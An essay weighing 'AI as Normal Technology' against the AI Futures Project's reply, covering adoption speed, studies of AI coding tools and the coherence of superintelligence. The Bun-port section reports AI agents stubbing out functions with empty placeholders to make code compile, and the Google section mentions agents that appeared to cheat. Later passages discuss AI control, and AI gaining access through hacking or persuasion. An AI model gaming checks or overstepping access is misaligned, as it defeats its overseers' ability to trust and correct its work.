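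Law also shows why a better exam may not solve the problem. Checking whether a model has sorted a client's request into the right area of law is easy because there is a correct answer. Court filings are much harder to score because they involve strategy, and good lawyers disagree about strategy. But automating filings would change the profession far more.

One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was about when machines would match human intelligence, which it defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their paper, forecasters gave machines a 95% chance of meeting that standard by 2040. The forecast is weak evidence about whether AI will replace professional workers.

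Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to give a tool to professionals doing realistic work and measure how much it helps. As of early 2025, they found that such studies usually showed a modest benefit and that the tools helped people more often than they replaced them, though translators and copywriters had lost a substantial number of jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of benchmarks is convincing, but it shows only that a high score is weak evidence of usefulness. A high-scoring model may still be very useful, so each profession needs its own study, repeated when the models improve.

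### A calculation with four stages

As a hypothetical example, suppose invention takes 1 year, innovation 2, adoption 4 and diffusion 10, for a total of 17 years if each stage follows the last. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall by about 5%, to 16.1 years. Even instant invention would save only one year. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took. Computer engineers know a version of this rule as Amdahl's law.

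The picture changes if AI also shortens the later stages.

| What AI speeds up | Invention | Innovation | Adoption | Diffusion | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| Invention, ten times | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16.1 |
| Invention and innovation, ten times | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 14.3 |
| The same, with adoption and diffusion twice as fast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 7.3 |
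| Every stage, ten times | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 |

Doubling the speed of the two slow stages saves 7 years, more than twice as much as speeding up the two fast stages tenfold. The disagreement is therefore about what slows adoption and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think these stages take time because people have to reorganise their work and institutions, which a better model does not do for them. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is so general, and in some ways so like a human colleague, that fitting it into existing work is nearly trivial. On this view, a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

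In practice, the stages also overlap, so adding them up overstates the delay. Developers change products in response to early users, and a firm that already uses a chatbot usually gets the next model through the same subscription, without repeating the whole process. Waymo took eleven years to open in its first city, two more to open in its second and another to open in its third. By October 2026 it was in 15. The time it took to launch in the first city was a poor guide to the speed of later launches, though each new city still had to be ready for the cars.

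### The teenage driver

Scott Alexander and his AI Futures Project colleagues challenge the driving example in their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, they write, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so any natural limit on how quickly driving can be learned must allow very fast learning. They suspect that driverless cars took so much longer because of poor data efficiency, meaning that the systems learned little from each example. They expect data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills, and see no reason for it to stop at the human level.

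Alexander and his colleagues say the same about social knowledge, which Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need slow and costly experiments on people to gain. Some people become very good at social science largely by reading history and dealing with others. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and Alexander and his colleagues ask how data-efficient it would have to be to learn something useful from those conversations.

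Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer when they write that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning efficient in every context. Language models can already learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but only a limited set of them. The teenager also starts with about sixteen years of experience seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. This weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it, because developers can also give a model a broad background by training it on a great deal of text and video before it learns to drive.

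The essay only hints at a better reply, which is that learning to drive safely is different from showing that you do. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a new system drives *n* million miles without a serious crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n* per million. To show that the system is no worse than people, its developer therefore needs 3 / 0.21, or about 14 million miles without a serious crash. That figure doesn't depend on how much practice the software needed to learn to drive.

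A teenager gets a licence after a short test partly because regulators have long experience with human drivers. A bad teenage driver also endangers only the people near one car, while a software flaw may be in every car a company owns.

Even so, the time that proof takes depends on the size of the fleet. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week, 100 cars need nearly three years to cover 14 million miles, and 4,000 cars need less than a month. Alexander and his colleagues are right that the process need not take two decades, and a company with a large fleet could test a much better learner quickly. Their objection is strongest where mistakes do little harm and anyone can check the result, as in much of programming. It is much weaker for drugs or economic policy, where cleverness cannot replace a trial and where Narayanan and Kapoor say societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow experiments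 to scale up rapidly.

### Cautious and aggressive adopters

Alexander and his colleagues also argue that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied only the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, where even the bold ones are careful, when the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. By contrast, in July 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X briefly took the chatbot down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

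Alexander and his colleagues think chatbots also spread differently from older software. Before a hospital could use a sepsis tool, its managers had to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the tool to their records and train the staff. A doctor needs only a browser to use ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and Alexander, himself a doctor, says this feels right to him. Another study found that use of AI among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. They call tools like Epic's a relic of the AI debate of the 2010s, though they concede that there was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

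Figures like these depend a great deal on what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The American Medical Association's figure of 12% for second opinions is also hard to reconcile with the 76% figure, unless the two surveys asked about different things or reached very different doctors. Alexander and his colleagues answer that hours are a poor measure of importance. They point to reports, which the Trump administration denies, that it took its 2025 tariff rates from a chatbot, which could have been done in a single session.

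The driverless car industry gives Narayanan and Kapoor their best evidence that aggressive companies do not end up leading. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind, and was due to close in 2025. Waymo, the most cautious of them, became the leader. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe Tesla as aggressive and facing lawsuits, but say it is too early to know how this will affect the company. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. It is hard to be sure from four companies, and Waymo's lead has yet to bring its parent division a profit.

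California's freeway ban in November 2026 supports the AI-as-normal-technology thesis, since a regulator was able to hold back even the leading company. But it also shows how much the self-driving example depends on licensing. Crashes are visible and a state can take away a car company's permit, whereas nobody needs a permit to ask a chatbot about a patient, and a bad answer may never be discovered.

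This objection weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about safety more than their forecast of gradual economic change. One careless organisation can cause a serious accident even if the average one is careful. The economic forecast can hold despite a good deal of reckless adoption, because national output depends on all firms. A few bold ones change it slowly unless they drive the others out of business, which did not happen with driverless cars. The objection is strongest when AI companies use their own models, because few outside obstacles slow them down.

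## AI coding tools, where adoption is fastest

Narayanan and Kapoor's stage model should work least well in software. Few programs need a safety regulator's approval, and a company can copy and distribute code at almost no cost. Programmers can often check code by running it, and they know how to adapt new tools to their work. If adoption and reorganisation slow AI even here, they will probably slow it more in hospitals and courts.

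Programmers have taken up AI quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. Their gains from it have been harder to measure. Daniotti and three co-authors (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised the number of contributions by only 3.6%. Their data predate the widespread use of agents that write, run and correct code.

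Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether AI speeds up their work. In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developers using AI thought they had finished 20% faster but had taken 19% longer (Quartz, 2026). METR later found some evidence of a speed-up with newer tools but called that evidence unreliable.

### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used Microsoft's records and public traces of AI use to work out when each developer adopted a tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI at the time may have been using it privately.

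GitHub records several steps between writing code and giving it to users. A commit is a saved bundle of changes. A pull request asks the other people on a project to check some changes and merge them into the main code. A release is a numbered version that users can install. Demirer and colleagues measured how much each kind of AI tool increased activity at each step, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

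| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents working alone on a task | +658% | +34% | +72% | no estimate |

The three rows add up to an increase of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The two totals are not quite comparable, because agents that work alone can't publish releases and so add only to the first. But the gap is almost as wide for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%.

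People may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting increase in commits. They found an increase of about 23% for Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, and much larger increases for AI tools.

The gap widens again when software reaches the public. Developers were adding about 100,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 between 2023 and early 2025. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people don't have the time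 to find and try them.

They explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which people's work at each step limits how much the step can produce. Suppose AI multiplies the work arriving at one step by A while human effort there stays the same. The step's output then grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to the incoming work, and σ measures how easily that work can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, doubling the incoming work raises output by about 43% at one step and by about 25% at the next. Even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the code has to pass through five more steps.

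Agents raised releases by about twice that much. Demirer and colleagues think this kind of excess occurs because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The model's limit therefore applies only to a tool that just writes code, and it rises each time AI takes over another step.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers at a single company between January 2024 and April 2026, work that GitHub's public records don't show. The company sells customer-support software and doesn't limit its developers' spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers by email to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

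The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The increase doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

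The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as much to review and they could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which reviewers wrote comments fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

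This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that when one stage of work speeds up, the other stages still limit the overall pace. It fits less well with their prediction that people will increasingly work as overseers of AI because firms will find control worth paying for. When oversight became scarce at this company, managers let people do less of it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

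Reviewers are also scarce in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Open-source maintainers answer to fewer customers than software companies do, so this is weak evidence about businesses, but it does show that people can remove a review bottleneck by skipping the review.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

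In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took him 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Sumner has an interest in the story, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he was using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

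He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at first none of it worked. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and kept working until the new version passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms that Bun supports.

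Copies of Claude interfered with one another's files, and when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He corrected the instructions each time and let Claude redo the work.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found traces of the Rust version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supports Sumner's claim that it had been running there since 17 June. In a test by Prisma, a database company, the old version leaked memory until it crossed a set limit, while the new version stayed well below it. The public release, version 1.4 (Bun, 2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port passed its tests. It also included many new features, so testing the port may account for only part of the delay.

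The port was unusually well suited to AI. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, whereas most software projects start with a vague idea of what customers want. The tests contained about a million checks that worked whatever language Bun was written in. Users didn't have to change anything, so diffusion caused little delay.

Even so, the port is evidence against the view that human review must always be the limit. Nobody could have carefully read a million new lines in 11 days. Sumner relied instead on tests and AI reviewers, while he watched and corrected the process. Where a project has good tests, AI can do much of the checking as well as the writing.

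### Google's operating system and open-world evaluations

The same month, Google said at its developer conference that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues objected in a post on 22 May. Google had disclosed that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, but not how many attempts it took to write. It said the final run needed no human guidance, but did not define guidance. It also described an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, and said its staff then added safeguards and started again.

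They also questioned whether the agents had built anything new. Simple operating systems are common student projects, and many are available online. Google said its agents might have reproduced existing code but didn't report checking. It did not publish the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't check.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want people to dismiss such demonstrations. They call them open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task, usually once, and the experimenter describes what happened. They think ordinary benchmarks can't cover tasks this long, partly because of the cost. They want independent researchers to run open-world evaluations under stricter rules, and their criticisms of Google suggest what those rules would require:

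- a clear record of each time a person intervened
- an account of the failed attempts and practice runs
- the cost, which Google did report ($916.92)
- the code and logs, so that others can check for copying and poor quality

Sumner's account of Bun does much better than Google's on most of these points. He describes the failures and his own part in fixing them, and anyone can inspect the code. Copying isn't a concern, because a port is supposed to reproduce an existing program. Still, a single success shows that a task is possible, but not how often similar attempts would fail. Companies also have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

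### Why deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think many people mistake the quick release of new AI capabilities for rapid social change. They wrote in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can now add a new capability to a product with hundreds of millions of users almost as soon as the capability exists, but diffusion depends on how many of those people use it, for how long and for what.

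Their example was ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first of them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. That figure was already out of date when they published it in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5 with a feature that chooses between models automatically, and the guide acknowledges that this raised the use of thinking models "dramatically".

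The change supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between inventing a method and building a good product from it, since the models had been available for a year before OpenAI made them easy to use. But it also shows that some barriers to use can disappear in weeks, without people learning anything new, when a developer chooses the model for them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that sending a harder question to a better model does not reorganise anyone's work, and that they expect this reorganisation to be slow.

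Programmers use AI much more than occasionally. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026. Doubling the number of pull requests still took ten months of heavy use, though that is quick compared with the decades factories took to see productivity gains from electricity.

### A lasting bottleneck or an early lag?

These results fit the normal-technology view if the bottleneck has moved from writing code to things people still do, such as reviewing it, deciding what to build and finding time to use new software. They would also fit an industry on its way to full automation, since coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025 and, as Quartz notes, a team may release code weeks or months after writing it. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later steps.

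The evidence so far is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing. Agents working alongside developers raised releases twice as much as autocomplete did. But releases rose about 28% as much as commits with autocomplete, and only 19% as much with these agents. The estimates for releases are too imprecise to read much into that difference. Among individual agents, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases.

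The two studies also differ on why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues followed people who began using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These users' gains had levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, which suggests that better models caused the growth. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, which suggests that practice matters. But they couldn't separate practice from better models, because when they tested an invented model release in August 2025 as a check, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. The cause matters because people learn slowly, whereas a new model reaches every user at once.

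Researchers could test which reading is right by following the same developers and companies over several more generations of models. If each new model raises releases about as much as it raises commits, even at companies that have not changed how they work, software development is heading for automation. If releases rise only where managers have reorganised review and testing, the stage model is right about software. Researchers could also look at older code. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A large gain in older code would suggest that better models can overcome obstacles that companies have built up over years.

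A company could also test whether people still need to review code. It could randomly assign some pull requests to human reviewers and the rest to AI reviewers, then count the serious defects in each group over the next year or two. If the groups did equally well, AI would have made human review unnecessary. If the code reviewed only by AI did worse, companies that cut human review would be accumulating defects that don't show up in a count of merged pull requests.

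## The species chart and whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

The superintelligence worldview is about machines that overtake people at nearly every kind of work. Writers who hold it often explain the idea with a chart that places a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human at rising points along one line of intelligence, with a future AI far beyond the human. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both used a version that puts a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, to suggest that a machine as intelligent as the village idiot would soon pass Einstein.

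Narayanan and Kapoor redraw the chart in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay in order to reject it. Their objections take up only a few paragraphs, and it helps to separate them:

- Nobody has a good definition of intelligence for comparing one species with another.
- Even with a definition, intelligence would not lie on a single scale.
- Intelligence is the wrong thing to study, because AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment.
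- Modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense already "superintelligent" beside people who lived before technology, although the two differ very little biologically.

If the objections about definition and scale are right, superintelligence is a meaningless idea. The objections about power and technology would leave the idea meaningful but far less important.

### Why species are hard to compare

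In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe why intelligence tests work poorly across species, although they wanted a measure that would work for all of them. Psychologists tend to design animal tests around human senses, yet rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell. Psychologists also can't tell a rat the goal, so they reward it with food, and a rat may fail because it can't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was. It is also unclear how to check that such a test works. Children's IQ scores predict how they will do at school, but if the equivalent outcome for a species were its number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

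IQ doesn't help us compare machines either, because it only ranks people relative to one another, while some machines could perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the chart. Its axis has no units, nobody can say how much cleverer a chimpanzee is than a mouse, and whoever draws it has to guess where to put the AI. It can't support any prediction about how intelligent AI will become. But the idea of superintelligence doesn't depend on the chart.

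### Better at everything without a total score

Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, needs no single axis because a reader can check it one domain at a time. Suppose three systems take four tests, each worth up to 100 points. These scores are invented:

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illness | 80 | 50 | 95 |
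| Negotiating | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Translating | 40 | 90 | 98 |
| Programming | 50 | 80 | 96 |

Whether A is more intelligent than B depends on how we weight the four tasks. If they all count equally, B leads by 65 points to 60. If diagnosis and negotiation count double, A leads by 65 to about 58. We can't determine the right weights from the scores, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a single scale is fair for A and B.

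System C does better than A and B on every task, which economists call Pareto dominance, so it ranks first whatever the weights. In symbols, if cᵢ > aᵢ for every task i, then Σ wᵢcᵢ > Σ wᵢaᵢ for any positive weights wᵢ. "C is better than A at everything" has a clear meaning even if the tests use units that can't be added together.

The definition is still somewhat vague. Someone has to choose the list of tasks and decide what counts as "greatly" better, though the second decision is often manageable within one task, for example by asking how often the best human wins. "Virtually all" also allows exceptions. If C scored only 60 at negotiating, it would lose to A there, and whether it still qualified as a superintelligence would depend on how much negotiating matters. Like most useful definitions, this one has borderline cases, but people can still recognise clear examples of what is and isn't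 a superintelligence.

### A formula for intelligence

To get a single scale, someone has to choose the weights. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this for every possible task at once. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E

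- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
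- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The choice matters a great deal. If there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 10 bits, an agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.225. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one would score about 0.201, so the formula would rank it lower. In the full measure, complex environments far outnumber simple ones and together count for more than the single one in this example, but each counts for very little. *A Decision Theoretic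 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula is also hard to apply, because no program can compute K(μ) in general. Legg and Veness (2011) admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from it is "not straightforward", though they built a prototype and used it to score some simple artificial agents. The formula also ignores how long an agent takes to think, which matters a lot outside the laboratory.

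The most damaging problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI, the idealized agent Hutter had designed to be optimal, scores near the bottom of the scale under some languages, and that any computer program can score near the top under a suitably chosen one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can put intelligence on one scale is therefore too strong logically, because Legg and Hutter did it. In practice they are right, since nobody can use the formula to rank a chimpanzee against a language model, and different versions of it would give different rankings. But if one agent earns more reward than another in every environment, every version ranks it higher, just as every set of weights gave the same result for C.

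### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, parodies the standard arguments against superintelligence with seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Several co-authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

The parody paper "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" claims to prove that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. It also claims to prove that humans are already universally large, since anyone can stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater, and that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. It concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

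Scott Alexander and his colleagues call the parody their favourite response to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the AI Futures Project's reply, they argue that even if it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, a jumbo jet clearly is. They think intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either without knowing that. If the world had contained only tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, "this will be more intelligent" would be a useful warning.

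The parody is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. A concept can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones, and the jumbo jet and System C are extreme cases for the same reason. But we know jumbo jets are possible because we have built them, and the parody does not show that any machine will be as far beyond people as Mozart was beyond the shrew.

The joke about a machine and a human together targets a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor do make, that no AI is more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help. That claim is as empty as the joke suggests if the person adds nothing to the machine's work, as in chess, but in most other jobs the person does add something.

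Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything in the parody and reply that it leaves out what matters, which is power. A blue whale is larger than a person by almost any measure, yet people decide whether blue whales survive.

### Does one factor explain AI test scores?

System C makes sense as an idea, but real AI systems might never look like it. If their skills improve together, a system that surpasses people might do so at nearly everything. If each skill develops separately, a system's profile will look more like A's or B's.

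People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that standard intelligence tests measure roughly the same thing. Alexander and his colleagues suggest in a footnote that language model benchmarks may show a similar pattern.

David Ilić tested this in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). He used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many different scores, on 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with a correlation of about 0.5.

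The 85% is less impressive than it sounds. If a school tested children aged 4 to 16 on reading, arithmetic and long jump, a single factor, age, would probably explain most of the variation. Models likewise differ enormously in size and training, and the leaderboards consisted of fairly similar written tests. Still, the result shows that whatever developers do to improve language models tends to raise many scores at once, as one would expect of a general technology.

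It does not put people and models on the same line, because Ilić compared models only with one another. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "jagged", superhuman in many ways but without a toddler's understanding of the world in others. Two language models may differ as System C does from a weaker copy of itself, while a language model and a person differ as A and B do. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and the test of the superintelligence worldview is whether their remaining weak spots disappear or move to other tasks.

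### Incoherent or impossible?

In their guide for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They don't say which definitions make it incoherent and which make it impossible. No single definition can do both, since nobody can show that a thing is impossible without knowing what it would be.

Superintelligence is incoherent if it means a point on the species chart. It is impossible under the definition that Narayanan and Kapoor use in the AI Snake Oil essay, systems that "far exceed human abilities on any conceivable task", but for the trivial reason that some tasks leave no room to far exceed humans. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, and no system can do much better than a child at guessing the toss of a fair coin.

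Bostrom's definition avoids both charges because "virtually all domains of interest" allows exceptions such as predicting coin tosses. To show that his kind of superintelligence is impossible, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that people already perform close to the limit in a large share of the domains that matter. They think this is true of many areas, but they commit themselves only on forecasting and persuasion, where they say chance leaves little room for improvement. Even if they are right about both, a system could fail to greatly outperform people in those two domains and still meet Bostrom's definition.

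Alexander and his colleagues see no reason for the limit to be at the human level in any field. They argue that talent has a long tail, so the best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Treating today's champion as the limit would be like learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is also the speed of light.

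A reader who broadly agreed with them pointed out in the comments that their examples show diminishing gains. Each generation of athletes runs faster than the last by a shrinking margin, and the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz is not exponentially bigger than the Titanic. The reader suggested arguing instead that AI improves differently from muscles and ships, for example because the number of transistors that fit in a building is still far from any physical limit. This is a better argument than the one from talent, but it supports only the possibility of more computing power, which does not raise performance equally in every field.

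Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that Alexander has misread them. They think human ability rises with better tools and data, including AI, and is not fixed by biology. So their claim that AI will not far surpass people refers to people who have the same AI. Their case for impossibility therefore depends on choosing that comparison, and it would be compatible with an AI that far surpassed every unaided person.

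Alexander and his colleagues argue that ruling out superintelligence would not remove the danger either. AI systems only as capable as the brightest humans could still work many times faster and be copied as many times as anyone wanted. A firm that could run a million such workers overnight would be hard to describe as normal, even if nobody called the workers superintelligent.

### Capability and power

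Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence" and talk about capability and power. In the AI Snake Oil essay, they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and treat it as a property of the AI system. Power depends on how people arrange the world around the system.

They illustrate the difference with the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It lists skills such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but also says that the system can act on the internet, order materials and direct experiments. A developer can test a system's skill at theorems in a laboratory, but the system can order materials only if someone has given it an account and a budget.

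Narayanan and Kapoor use human history as evidence that power can grow without any change in the brain. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and what changed afterwards was their knowledge, tools and institutions. This shows that intelligence alone brings little power. But chimpanzees have had at least as long and have built nothing comparable, so something about human minds was also necessary. A capable AI would not have to repeat those 100,000 years, because its training data already contains much of what people learned. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people own the factories, bank accounts and laboratories, and can decide which of them to let AI control.

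Some capabilities are ways of getting power, so the two are not entirely separate. A system that is good at finding security flaws may be able to get into an account it was never given access to, and one that is good at persuasion may talk someone into letting it in. Keeping such a system's power low depends on defences that hold against its own abilities. The distinction between capability and power looks clearer in Amodei's first list than it would in one that included hacking, because a model that only proves theorems doesn't raise this problem.

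### Where each side would break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to restate the fear of superintelligence as a chain with two arrows:

AI systems become more capable → they gain power → people lose control

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and says it is irrelevant whether they become superhuman. That leaves people two ways to intervene, which are to stop capable systems from gaining much power or to make sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests.

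People who hold the superintelligence worldview are pessimistic about stopping capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit the power of these systems with methods engineers already use, such as giving each program access only to what its task requires. They doubt that anyone can make a model itself reliably safe. One reason is that harm often depends on context. A marketing department or a fraudster could send the same persuasive email, and the model that writes it has no information about which one will.

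Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that alignment can make the power problem worse. A model would judge requests better if it could see the user's search history and personal files. Some safety proposals would give models more of this access or let them make more safety decisions themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor say people would then have created superintelligence "in the sense of power" in the name of safety.

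Alexander and his colleagues accept that control is valuable while AI is near the human level, because it gives people more time. They think it fails against something much more capable, and borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else but useless against Mossad. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still worry about their staff's loyalty, because no security rule fully protects them from a hostile insider. In this analogy, alignment means making sure the AI is not a spy.

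The analogy is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI is already an insider with Mossad's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether anyone has to put it in that position. Besides checking loyalty, intelligence agencies limit what each officer can see, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing with AI. This has often limited the damage when an officer who seemed loyal turned out to be a spy.

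A more ordinary threat to their position is that people hand power to AI because it is convenient. At the software company where AI doubled the number of code changes per developer, managers let human review shrink, with no hostile AI involved. Code changes at one company are very different from control of a power grid, but the example shows that limiting an AI system's power takes continued effort from people who often have good reasons to stop.

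### Whether AGI is a milestone

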